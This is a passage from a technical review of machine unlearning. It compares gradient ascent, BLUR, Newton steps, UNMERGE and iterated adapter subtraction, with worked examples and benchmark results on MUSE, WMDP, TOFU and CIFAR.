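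Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that minimizing a weighted sum of the losses is a different problem from the bilevel one, which minimizes the retain loss among the solutions that minimize the forgetting loss. Their example has one parameter, a forgetting loss of $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$ and a retain loss of $(\theta-2)^2$. The forgetting loss is lowest anywhere between −1 and 1, and within that range the retain loss is lowest at 1. But if the forgetting loss has a weight of 1 or more, the weighted sum also has its minimum at exactly 1. This happens because the forgetting loss has sharp corners. With smooth losses, a weighted sum generally approaches the bilevel solution only as the weight on the forgetting loss grows without limit.

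Their measurements give a better reason to set priorities. They trained Llama 2 on MUSE's news articles using an equally weighted sum of NPO and a retain loss. The forget and retain gradients pointed in mostly opposing directions, and the combined update kept switching between favouring one loss and the other. Other weights between 0.5 and 2 gave similar results.

BLUR removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, then adds the rest to a forget step. A small enough step lowers the forgetting loss whatever the retain gradient is. BLUR computes both gradients at the same weights, so their order doesn't affect the result.

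Strict priority only makes sense if the forgetting loss has a minimum that the model can reach. Neither ascent on cross-entropy nor NPO has one, so the set $\Theta$ is empty for both. The convergence proof for BLUR assumes bounded losses and gradients. It guarantees that the forget gradient becomes small on average, but not that the model reaches the best possible forgetting.

On the MUSE news articles, BLUR with NPO scored 29.0 on forget-set knowledge and 46.7 on retain-set knowledge, compared with 43.9 and 37.5 for the weighted sum. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the same rule to losses that act on a model's internal activations. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 26.9% with BLUR and 31.2% with the weighted sum, and general knowledge was almost the same. These are clear gains over joint updating, but the experiments include no alternating method. The priority on forgetting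 also suits suppression better than data removal, because BLUR eliminated verbatim recall of the news articles, while retraining leaves some.

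## Where repeated ascent and descent ends up

Even if every round of unlearning were one small step of ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set, the process could still diverge or converge to the wrong model.

### Growth near the original optimum

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyse joint updates that start close to a model's original optimum, the weights at which training ended. They assume that the gradient of every single example is zero there, so that nearby gradients come only from curvature. If $d_k$ is the deviation from the optimum after $k$ steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\alpha$ the share of weight given to forgetting, then on average

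$$d_{k+1} = J\,d_k, \qquad J = I - \eta(1-\alpha)H_R + \eta\alpha H_F.$$

The retain Hessian $H_R$ shrinks the deviation and the forget Hessian $H_F$ enlarges it. Take one direction with retain curvature 1 and forget curvature 3, and set $\alpha = 0.4$. Each step multiplies the deviation by

$$1 - 0.6\,\eta + 1.2\,\eta = 1 + 0.6\,\eta.$$

The deviation doubles in about 12 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and in about 116 with $\eta = 0.01$, so a smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

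Changing the balance between the two steps does stop the growth. In this direction, the deviation grows only if $\alpha$ is above a quarter. Below that, it shrinks and the model returns to its original optimum, having forgotten nothing. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* shrinks the forget step but not the retain step, which changes the balance as well as the speed. Here, a forget step less than a third the size of the retain step would stop the growth. But except exactly on the boundary, the linear model either returns to where it started or diverges, so it never settles at a new point.

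With fully trained adapters, the merge coefficients instead determine how fast deviations from the original optimum grow. If that optimum fits both datasets, a retain merge multiplies the deviation by $1-\lambda$ and a forget merge multiplies it by $1+\mu$ in directions where both losses curve. In the entity-recognition run by Xie and colleagues, the factors for the three rounds are 0.98, 0.91 and 0, so these deviations shrink. In directions where only the forget loss curves, the retain merges have no effect, and the three forget merges together double the deviation. The real run was messier than this calculation, but the calculation suggests that the merge coefficients matter more for stability than the learning rate.

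### Divergence from mini-batch noise

Chang and Khanna's main theorem is about mini-batches. Each batch gives a slightly different $J$, and this randomness can drive a model away from the optimum even when the average $J$ would bring it back. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by either 1.5 or 0.4, with equal chance. The average factor is 0.95, but the average squared factor is 1.205, so the expected squared deviation grows by about a fifth every step. The deviation still shrinks in a typical run, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.6. The growth in the average comes from rare runs with unusually many 1.5 steps.

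The strength of this effect depends on *coherence*, the degree to which different examples curve the loss in the same directions. For $n$ examples that each curve the loss equally strongly along a single direction, the coherence $\sigma$ is 1 if the directions are all perpendicular and $n$ if they are all the same. For unlearning, Chang and Khanna compute it over every pair of one retained and one forgotten example, after mixing the two Hessians in each pair. With $n_r$ retained examples, $n_f$ forgotten ones and batches of size $B$, they prove that the expected squared deviation grows without limit if

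$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B - 1} + \alpha\,n_r\sqrt{n_f/B - 1}\right)},$$

where $D$ is the average of the mixed Hessians and $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ is its largest curvature. High coherence raises the threshold. If retained and forgotten examples curve the loss the same way, ascent on one set largely cancels descent on the other, and the model hardly moves.

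They tested the threshold on artificial Hessians with 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a largest curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 1 and batches of 10, the formula predicts divergence when $\sigma$, which can be at most 2,500, is below about 141. They counted a setting as divergent if most of its repeated runs grew a thousandfold within 1,000 steps, and the observed boundary was close to the predicted one. Unlike the growth in the first example, this divergence disappears at a small enough learning rate, because the effect of the noise is proportional to $\eta^2$ while the average pull towards the optimum is proportional to $\eta$.

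The paper's definition of success is a problem. It counts unlearning as a failure if the model stays near its original optimum and as a success if the model diverges, on the grounds that many researchers score unlearning by the loss on the forget set or the distance between weights. But a process that diverges without limit can't stop at the retrained model. The paper also assumes that the original optimum is a minimum of the retain loss, so the linear model gives no reason to count staying there as a failure.

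Their test on real images has the same problem. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pictures, which forces it to memorise, and then applied joint updates to forget a tenth of the data. After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. This supports their prediction that memorised examples are easier to forget, although the standard deviations were around 2. But guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a model with a loss of 5.6 is confidently wrong about the forgotten pictures, unlike a model that has never seen them.

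### Why the balance point is not the retrained model

The linear model holds only near the optimum. Further away, the retain term can grow to match the forget term and stop the process. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes gradient difference as ending at a "cliff-side stationary point".

At such a point the two gradients balance:

$$\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = w\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

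If training finds a minimum, the retrained model satisfies $\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = 0$. A combined update starting from that model would move away from it unless the forget gradient there is also zero.

A model with a single weight $x$ that estimates an average shows this. Let the loss on each data point be half its squared distance from $x$. Nine retained points average 0 and one forgotten point is 10, so the original optimum is 1 and the retrained one is 0. Descending on the nine retained points and ascending on the forgotten one gives the total gradient

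$$9x - (x - 10) = 8x + 10,$$

which is zero at $x = -1.25$. The process starts at 1, passes the right answer and comes to rest on the other side. Stopping it at 0 would give the retrained model, but only someone who already knew the answer could do that.

### Tests against a hundred retrained models

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, measured how close ascent methods get to the retrained model. They used a CIFAR-10 image classifier small enough to retrain many times. Their measure, KLoM, comes from *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). For each picture, it takes the margin by which a model scores the correct class above the others, and compares the distribution of that margin across 100 unlearned models with the distribution across 100 retrained models. A score of 0 means the two distributions match. They report the 95th percentile over pictures, so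 a method that matches on average but fails on more than 5% of pictures still scores badly.

They used nine forget sets of 10 to 500 pictures each. Three were chosen at random, and the other six contained pictures that lie far along the main patterns of influence between training examples. For each set, they tried 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for plain ascent, and 48 settings for a method that follows ascent with descent on the retain set.

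Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. On a forget set made of the most influential pictures, no run showed signs of unlearning. On a set of 100 pictures from the second pattern, some runs with both ascent and descent did improve, but forgetting this 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much compute as retraining. SCRUB, the alternating method described earlier, stayed close to the original model throughout.

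When only 10 random pictures had to be forgotten, some runs of plain ascent seemed to work. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs meant trying many learning rates and stopping times and comparing the results with retrained models. Anyone who already has a hundred retrained models doesn't need to unlearn. The researchers also found that an easy dataset can hide failure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the original and retrained models are so alike that a method can score well while barely changing the model.

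For random forget sets, they also work out how well the retrained model should still do. To that model, the forget set is just another test set. By a standard inequality for averages, the probability that its accuracy on a random forget set $F$ differs from its test accuracy by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2\exp(-2\,|F|\,\epsilon^2).$$

For 500 pictures and a gap of ten percentage points, that probability is less than one in 10,000. So if the retrained model gets 90% of test pictures right, it should get at least 80% of the forgotten ones right.

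They conclude that unlearning a random set by ascent inevitably degrades the model. The inequality supports only the narrower claim that damage begins when ascent pushes forget accuracy below test accuracy. The original model is usually more accurate on pictures it trained on than on new ones, so a little ascent brings its forget accuracy closer to test accuracy, as unlearning should. Stopping exactly at test accuracy would still match only the average, and different pictures are unlearned at different rates.

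### When the first step already goes the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also found a case in which ascent, unlike in the averaging example, doesn't even start in the right direction. They consider a linear classifier whose examples fall into groups, each using its own coordinate, so that one can solve for each weight $x$ separately. An example that uses the coordinate has loss $e^{-x}$, which decreases as the weight grows. A ridge penalty, $\tfrac12\rho x^2$, keeps the weight from growing too large.

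Let $p_D$, $p_R$ and $p_F$ be the shares of the full dataset, the retain set and the forget set that use the coordinate. Setting the gradients to zero gives

$$x_{\text{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{p_D}{\rho}\right), \quad x_{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{p_R}{\rho}\right), \quad x_{\text{ascent-descent}} = W\!\left(\frac{p_R - p_F}{\rho}\right),$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$. It rises with $z$ for positive $z$.

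Suppose there are 90 retained and 10 forgotten examples, 20 of the retained ones use the coordinate, and $\rho = 0.01$. The number of forgotten examples that use the coordinate varies in the table.

| Forgotten examples using the coordinate | Original weight | Retrained weight | Ascent-descent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 0.90 |
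| 3 | 2.30 | 2.28 | falls without limit |

With one such example, retraining raises the weight slightly, because 22.2% of the remaining data use the coordinate, up from 21%. Ascent uses only the forgotten example, which had been pushing the weight up, so it pushes the weight down. The weight moves about nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Since it moves away from the retrained value from the first step, no stopping time would be better than leaving the model unchanged. With three such examples, ascent moves the weight in the right direction, but the weight should fall by only about 0.02 and instead never stops falling.

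Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the statistical dependence between the two sets, but it also depends on the penalty. They average the loss over the data but keep $\rho$ fixed, so removing data strengthens each remaining example relative to the penalty. If retraining kept the old balance between each example and the penalty, the retrained weight in the one-example case would be 2.21. Ascent-descent would then start in the right direction but go about eleven times too far. Correlation alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal here, though the reversal can happen in real training because it is common to average the loss and keep the penalty fixed.

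Alternating ascent and descent doesn't help. With small steps, it gives the same equation, except that the penalty counts twice, once in each step. In the one-example case, the weight would settle at 1.44, even further from 2.28.

Finishing with descent on the retain set can't always undo the damage either. In another of their examples, a tiny nonlinear classifier's training data includes four identical positive examples, two of which are to be forgotten. Retraining without those two would leave the decision boundary where it is, because the other two are enough to hold it there. But ascent on the two forgotten copies exactly cancels descent on the two retained ones, so the model behaves as if all four had been removed, and its boundary moves to a position that misclassifies the retained copies. That position is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further descent on the retain set can't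 move the boundary away from it. Using different learning rates for the two steps would fix this case, but they point out that a similar failure can be constructed for any ratio of the rates.

### Two models with the same data and different histories

So far the retrained model has been a single known target. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods using only forget-set gradients can't reliably reach it, because the right update depends on the order in which the model learned its data. Developers train language models in stages, for instance on instructions, then on facts, then on refusing harmful requests. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders can end up with different weights.

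They prove this for linear regression with more weights than data. Let two models differ by $\Delta_0$ before unlearning. Gradient ascent on the squared loss over $k$ forget examples, collected in a matrix $X$, changes the difference to

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

after $t$ steps. The forget labels cancel in the subtraction, and the part of the difference that the forget examples can detect grows exponentially. If it grows by 5% a step, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.3 after 100 steps. Once the two models are far enough apart, at most one of them can be close to any given target.

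Giving each model its own target, namely retraining in its own order, would only delay the failure in the theorem, because the gap between the models grows exponentially while the distance between two fixed targets stays the same. The language-model experiments avoid this problem by design. They used five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics and refusals. Only the position of the refusal stage changed, and the other three stages always came in the same order. Without the refusal stage, the training is identical in every case, so all four versions of a model share one target.

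They then used ascent or NPO to make each version forget its refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell after one pass through the forget set.

| Position of refusal stage | Llama 8B, ascent | Llama 8B, NPO | Qwen 1.5B, ascent | Qwen 1.5B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
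| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In all but one combination of model and method, models forgot most slowly when they had learned the refusals last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the training order. Most of these figures come from a single run. Repeating the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four random seeds gave confidence intervals that were narrow at first and widened as unlearning went on.

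Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can achieve at most two of three aims: matching the retrained model, working whatever the training history, and using only gradients from the forget set. But they compare models after the same number of steps, and a model that forgets slowly could be run for longer until its forget score reached the target. Its other abilities might still suffer. At a higher learning rate, the Qwen 1.5B version that had learned refusals last was the slowest to forget and also lost the most knowledge of the TOFU authors.

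### Finding a place to stop

Stopping early is the natural way to avoid overshooting, and theory supports it in some simple cases. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single ascent step is enough to unlearn an example in linear and small two-layer models. Intuitively, the model has overfitted the example, so its loss on that example is too low, and one ascent step corrects this. But the step has to be the right size, and nothing in gradient ascent shows when it has gone far enough.

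Some researchers stop unlearning when the error on the forget set reaches a threshold. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) makes a speech recogniser forget recordings and stops when the recogniser gets 75% of the words in them wrong. The exact threshold mattered little, because the error stayed nearly flat for several epochs and then jumped, often rising from 60% to 80% within one epoch. That makes the rule easy to apply, but it doesn't show that a model retrained without the recordings would make that many errors.

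*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) uses data to set the stopping point instead. Before unlearning, the method measures the model's loss on comparable text that is outside the forget set and was not used in training. It uses these losses to set a target band for each forget example. When an example's loss is below its band, the update is almost ordinary gradient ascent. Inside the band, the upward push on the loss fades, and above it a second term can push the loss back down. Yao tested this on the news articles in MUSE and compared it with a version that has only the lower limit. The middle columns of the table show where a sample of examples ended up.

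| Limits used | Steps | Below band | Inside | Above | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower only | 40 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 1.79 |
| Lower only | 50 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% | 2.17 |
| Both | 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 1.60 |
| Both | 50 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 1.85 |

The upper limit reduces overshooting, but even with both limits, at most about one example in six landed inside its band. All the examples share the same weights, so raising the loss on one also changes the loss on others. Ten extra steps nearly doubled the share above the band. The right number of steps also varied with the random seed. In one of three runs, 93% of examples were still below their bands after 50 steps. Yao therefore picks the saved checkpoint at which about half the examples are below the lower limit, and doesn't claim that the result matches a retrained model. A stopping rule based on loss also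 can't help with the classifier above, because the first step already goes the wrong way.

### Using the retain data to reach the target

The impossibility result of Yu and colleagues does not cover methods that use retain data, and some of these provably approach the retrained model. The averaging example shows how little has to change. Ascent overshot because it recomputed the forget gradient at every step. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) computes it once, at the original weights, and then keeps it fixed. In the example, the forget gradient at $x = 1$ is −9. The nine retained points contribute the change in their gradient since the start, $9(x-1)$, so the total is

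$$9(x - 1) + 9 = 9x,$$

which is zero at $x = 0$, the retrained value. The method works because the retain and forget gradients cancel at the original optimum, so the fixed forget gradient stands in for the whole retain gradient there. Only the change since then has to be estimated, and a sample of the retain data is enough for that. It does assume that training had really reached an optimum, which large language models seldom do. A Newton step, which the next section describes, aims at the same target in one move.

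Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, study two methods that leave out ascent and use only ordinary descent on the retain set. One continues from the final weights. The other returns to a checkpoint saved $K$ steps before the end of training and takes $K$ steps without the forget set. For losses with a single minimum and enough curvature everywhere, continuing from the final weights can give the tighter guarantee. Deep networks don't have such losses, and their final weights may lie at a stationary point that descent can't leave. Rewinding avoids this by restarting from weights saved before training reached that point.

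Both methods add random noise to the final weights, so that no test can reliably distinguish the result from retraining in the sense defined at the start. The guarantee is demanding. If $\Sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, one version requires noise with standard deviation

$$\frac{\Sigma}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\delta}}$$

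on every weight, and guarantees the pair $(\varepsilon, 2\delta)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 31 times $\Sigma$. Unless the two models are already extremely close, so much noise would ruin a large network.

### If the retrained model is not the aim

Xie and colleagues want to suppress abilities, so a model that differs from the retrained one isn't necessarily a failure. Yoon and colleagues point out that this difference can even be necessary. If the forget set contributed to a useful skill, a model that matched the retrained one would have to lose that skill too. A method that keeps the skill may be better for users, but it hasn't removed the data's influence.

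Suppression still needs some standard for success. Lee and colleagues, like Triantafillou and colleagues, use a model trained without the unwanted material as the standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead sets the standard that restoring the ability should take about as many resources as teaching it to a model that never had it. Partial suppression can still reduce risk, especially for models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers.

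Training history matters under either standard. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model three kinds of reply to 40 harmful requests: a refusal and two differently worded openings that complied. They taught the replies in all six possible orders, then used ascent to unlearn one of the compliant openings. In four orders, only that opening became unlikely, while the other, equally harmful one stayed likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the target opening first, both became less likely than the refusal.

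## Iterated against one-shot unlearning: the measured comparisons

The Newton step provides the best theoretical case for a single edit. It uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, so it can move directly to a minimum that gradient descent would take many steps to approach.

Suppose the original weights $\theta_0$ minimise the loss on all the training data, $L_R + L_F$, where both the retain loss $L_R$ and the forget loss $L_F$ are sums over examples. The two gradients then cancel at $\theta_0$, so $\nabla L_R(\theta_0) = -\nabla L_F(\theta_0)$. A Newton step on the retain loss multiplies its gradient by the inverse of its Hessian $H_R$:

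$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_R(\theta_0) = \theta_0 + H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\theta_0).$$

The step starts from the forget gradient, as ascent does, but rescales it by the inverse retain curvature. In the averaging example from the previous section, the forget gradient is −9 and the retain curvature is 9, so the step goes from 1 to $1 - 9/9 = 0$, the retrained value.

The Newton step is exact for a quadratic retain loss and approximate for other losses, where it works best when the retrained model is close to the starting model. In the earlier example with a ridge penalty, ascent started in the wrong direction even though only one example was being forgotten. A Newton step on the retain objective, including the penalty, moves that weight from 2.239 to 2.277, close to the retrained value of 2.278.

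With many weights, the inverse Hessian moves the model far in directions where the retained data barely constrain it, and only a little in the others. For a forget gradient of $(1, 1)$ and retain curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the Newton step is $(0.1, 10)$. An ascent step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $(0.1, 0.1)$, which is right in the first direction but a hundred times too short in the second. Descent on the retain loss at the same rate would need about 460 steps to cover 99% of the distance in the second direction. Many small steps can therefore make up for not knowing the curvature.

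If the retain loss is quadratic and a retain adapter can represent the necessary change, training the adapter to convergence from the original weights ends at the same point as the Newton step. Merging the adapter once with coefficient 1 would then remove the forget set's influence without any subtraction.

Large networks don't satisfy these assumptions. The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. If a model fits every training example perfectly, its forget gradient is zero, so the Newton step doesn't remove the memorised data.

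### When one ascent step is enough

If the training examples hardly overlap, plain gradient ascent can do without the Hessian. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves this for linear classifiers and some two-layer networks. After training nearly to convergence, a linear classifier's weights are close to a weighted sum of its training examples,

$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i,$$

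where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$ (1 or −1) and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the example influences the decision boundary. The loss gradient for one example points along that example, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts its term from the sum and leaves the other terms alone.

If the examples are exactly perpendicular, the classifier's output on the forgotten one is zero after the first step, so it favors neither class. A second such step would make it misclassify the example, so repeating the edit does harm in this setting.

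The condition on overlap is strict. With 100 examples of length one, the linear theorem allows an inner product of at most 0.00025 between any two. Random directions are typically that close to perpendicular only in about 16 million dimensions or more. The limit for two-layer networks is even tighter because it also shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Forget and retain texts for a language model share vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, so they overlap far more than this.

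Forgetting several examples at once also requires a separate coefficient for each, which ordinary gradient ascent on their average loss doesn't provide. The theorem doesn't cover repairing the model on the retain set afterwards.

### A single subtraction that takes the retain set into account

Plain negation subtracts everything the model learned from the forget set, including what the retain set also relies on. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, try to subtract only the part that the retain set does not rely on. They start from the total change that training made to each layer's weights. They run the data through the model once and record each layer's inputs, which on forget examples lie mostly along a few directions. They restrict the edit to those directions.

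Within them, the method removes as much of the trained change as it can, subject to two penalties. One, of strength $\beta$, discourages changes along directions that the retain set uses. The other, of strength $\gamma$, keeps the whole edit small. In the exact solution, the edit takes a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \beta\sigma^2}$$

of the trained change along each direction, where $\sigma$ is 0 if the retain set does not use the direction and 1 if it shares it fully. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, the edit would take all of an unshared direction and a quarter of a fully shared one. Tang and colleagues then multiply the edit by a merge coefficient and subtract it once.

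The test was to make a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 forget a group of five related classes, such as trees. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over three such groups.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | |
| Plain negation | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 4 |
| Repeated ascent and descent | 0.3 | 96.6 | 73.8 | 23 |
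| UNMERGE | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 8 |

The single edit came closer than repeated gradient steps to the retrained model on all three measures. The table shows the best of three variants in this setting, and a different variant worked best when the classifier had been trained from scratch. The method also needs forget examples with something in common. It barely changed the model when the forget set was made up of randomly selected images, although no other method in the comparison matched retraining in that case either.

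Tang and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on a language model. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, their method scored 0.13 on forget quality and 0.630 on utility. The closest competitor, RMU, scored 0.09 and 0.633. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget text in a random direction. A model trained only on the retain data had a utility of 0.650. These results are too close to rank the two methods.

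None of these tests included iterated adapters, but they weaken one argument for iteration, that a single subtraction offers too little control over the damage. Although plain negation has this problem, a subtraction computed using the retain set can avoid much of it.

### Toxicity and coding, merge by merge

Xie and colleagues used coefficients of −3, +0.3 and −0.2 in their single-round toxicity run, and −4, +1 and −0.4 in their single-round coding run.

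For toxicity, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote 25 continuations of each prompt in an especially provocative set. The score is the highest toxicity rating among the 25, averaged over the prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text measures side effects. For coding, MBPP is the share of short Python problems that the model solves at the first attempt. GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics problems, an ability the model should keep.

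| Stage | Toxicity | Perplexity | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 | 0.659 | 0.744 |
| First subtraction | 0.342 | 7.81 | 0.053 | 0.596 |
| Repair | 0.469 | 6.87 | 0.106 | 0.682 |
| Second subtraction | 0.305 | 7.55 | 0.003 | 0.651 |

On both tasks, the final model had forgotten more and retained more than the model after the first subtraction. This is the most direct evidence that a round improves on a single subtraction. But the first subtraction accounts for 91% of the final drop in toxicity and 92% of the drop in MBPP, so the later steps made only a modest correction.

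The toxicity correction is particularly small. Xie and colleagues also report the share of outputs that count as toxic. On the provocative prompts, every share is a multiple of 1/104, which suggests that the test used 104 prompts. The share was 4.8%, or five prompts, both after the first subtraction and at the end.

Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from new learning rather than repair. The retain adapter brought perplexity on Wikipedia text to 6.87, better than the original model's 7.21. Xie and colleagues don't name the retain data for this task, so it is unclear how closely the data resembled the test text.

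For coding, the retain set was the training portion of GSM8K. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose by 5.5 percentage points, about three standard errors, between the first subtraction and the end. Training on similar problems could explain part of that rise. Training on worked arithmetic might also lead a model to answer programming requests with prose, which would score zero on MBPP even if the model could still program.

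### What came from the data and what came from the rounds

The table includes single subtractions with self-generated forget data and with "external" forget data, taken from existing datasets, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the rounds. DPO trains a model to prefer some answers over others, and Ext-Sub is the two-adapter method described earlier. The entity columns give F1 on people and mean F1 on the four entity types to keep.

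| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Person F1 | Kept F1 | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.687 | 8.96 | 0.414 | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.701 | 7.21 | 0.345 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.746 |
| Ext-Sub | 0.445 | 7.86 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.066 | 0.553 |
| One subtraction, external data | 0.448 | 10.41 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| One subtraction, own data | 0.342 | 7.81 | 0.247 | 0.280 | 0.053 | 0.596 |
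| Iterated, own data | 0.305 | 7.55 | 0.143 | 0.493 | 0.003 | 0.651 |

CMD, a detoxification method that they tried only on the first task, reached a toxicity of 0.657 at a perplexity of 8.65.

On toxicity, about nine tenths of the perplexity improvement over external data came from switching to self-generated data, before any iteration. The switch lowered perplexity from 10.41 to 7.81, and iterating then lowered it to 7.55. The choice of prompts also mattered. When the model answered prompts from a different collection of internet comments, one subtraction gave a perplexity of 9.62 at about the same toxicity.

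The toxicity score for external data is uncertain. In a separate comparison of data sources, Xie and colleagues report it as 0.325 instead of 0.448, at nearly the same perplexity, and don't explain the difference. If 0.325 is right, their full method lowered toxicity by only 0.02 more than a single subtraction of an external adapter did, and its main advantage is lower perplexity.

On coding, a single subtraction with external data beat one with the model's own data on both measures. It also matched the iterated method on GSM8K and came within 1.6 percentage points of it on MBPP, even though it used no mathematics problems.

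The rounds seem to matter most for entity recognition, although some of the rise in F1 on the kept types comes from the teaching described earlier.

RMU reduced coding accuracy on MBPP by about 70% while keeping mathematics accuracy on GSM8K at its original level. Iterated editing nearly eliminated coding ability but lowered mathematics accuracy by nine points. Which method is better depends on how much forgetting the developer needs.

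### Results on Mistral

Xie and colleagues repeated all three tasks on Mistral-7B-Instruct but report only the final scores, so we can't separate the effect of the rounds from that of the data.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Person F1 | Kept F1 | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 5.03 | 0.377 | 0.276 | 0.526 | 0.376 |
| One subtraction, external data | 0.344 | 132.43 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.337 |
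| Iterated, own data | 0.419 | 5.66 | 0.032 | 0.306 | 0.000 | 0.441 |

The iterated method looks far better here, partly because the one-shot baseline did so badly. Its perplexity of 132 and F1 of zero on every entity type show that the subtraction had wrecked the model. Xie and colleagues say they tuned the subtraction coefficient, but a smaller one would presumably have damaged the model less.

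GSM8K accuracy rose from 37.6% to 44.1%, well above the original. Forgetting how to program is unlikely to make a model better at arithmetic, so this gain is the clearest sign that repair on the GSM8K training data taught the model new skills.

### Did smaller steps lead to a better result?

The coding run described earlier comes closest to a test of step size. It aimed to remove 60% of the ability per round instead of 90%. If none of the ability returned between subtractions, about two and a half subtractions at 60% would remove as much as one at 90%, because $0.4^{2.5} \approx 0.1$.

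The gentler run ended with a similar balance between forgetting and retaining, which is some evidence against the claim that small steps find a better trade-off. The comparison covers only one task and two settings. Because both runs were iterated, it also can't show whether iteration beats a single edit.

### The missing controls

The most useful comparison would be with one subtraction followed by one carefully chosen repair. Each run produces a model like this along the way, but Xie and colleagues chose its coefficients knowing that another subtraction would follow.

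Their scores allow a rough estimate of what a weaker repair would have done. If toxicity and perplexity both changed in proportion to the repair coefficient, about a quarter of the repair would have reached the final perplexity of 7.55. Toxicity would then have been about 0.38, compared with 0.305 after the full round. For coding, matching the final GSM8K score would have taken about 63% of the repair and left MBPP at about 0.09 instead of 0.003. So the second subtraction probably did more than a weaker repair could have. But the tables don't rule out that a stronger first subtraction followed by a repair would have done as well.

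The methods also used different amounts of training. Plain negation trains one adapter, while the iterated method involves three with one round after the initial subtraction and seven with three rounds. Giving the one-shot method the same amount of computation, through longer training or more forget data, would show whether the extra computation matters more than how the iterated method divides it.

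The comparisons also leave out joint training that trains a single adapter by descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set at the same time, with the same data and number of steps. This would directly optimize the objective that the rounds supposedly approximate. If it did as well as the rounds, alternating and merging would have no added benefit.

Xie and colleagues don't describe separate validation data for choosing the coefficients. If they chose them using the test scores, the final results are too optimistic. The bias would favour the iterated method, because a three-round run has seven coefficients to adjust and plain negation has one.

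### Pruning in one pass or in many

Researchers have compared single and repeated edits more directly in pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability while keeping performance on general text. They divided each neuron's average activation on code, ignoring sign, by its average activation on general text, and deleted the neurons with the highest ratios.

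The iterated version deleted 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, measured the activations again in the damaged model, and repeated. The single-pass version measured the activations once and deleted the same total number of neurons all at once. Iteration was expected to help because when one part of a network is removed, another part sometimes takes over its task, and only a fresh measurement can detect this.

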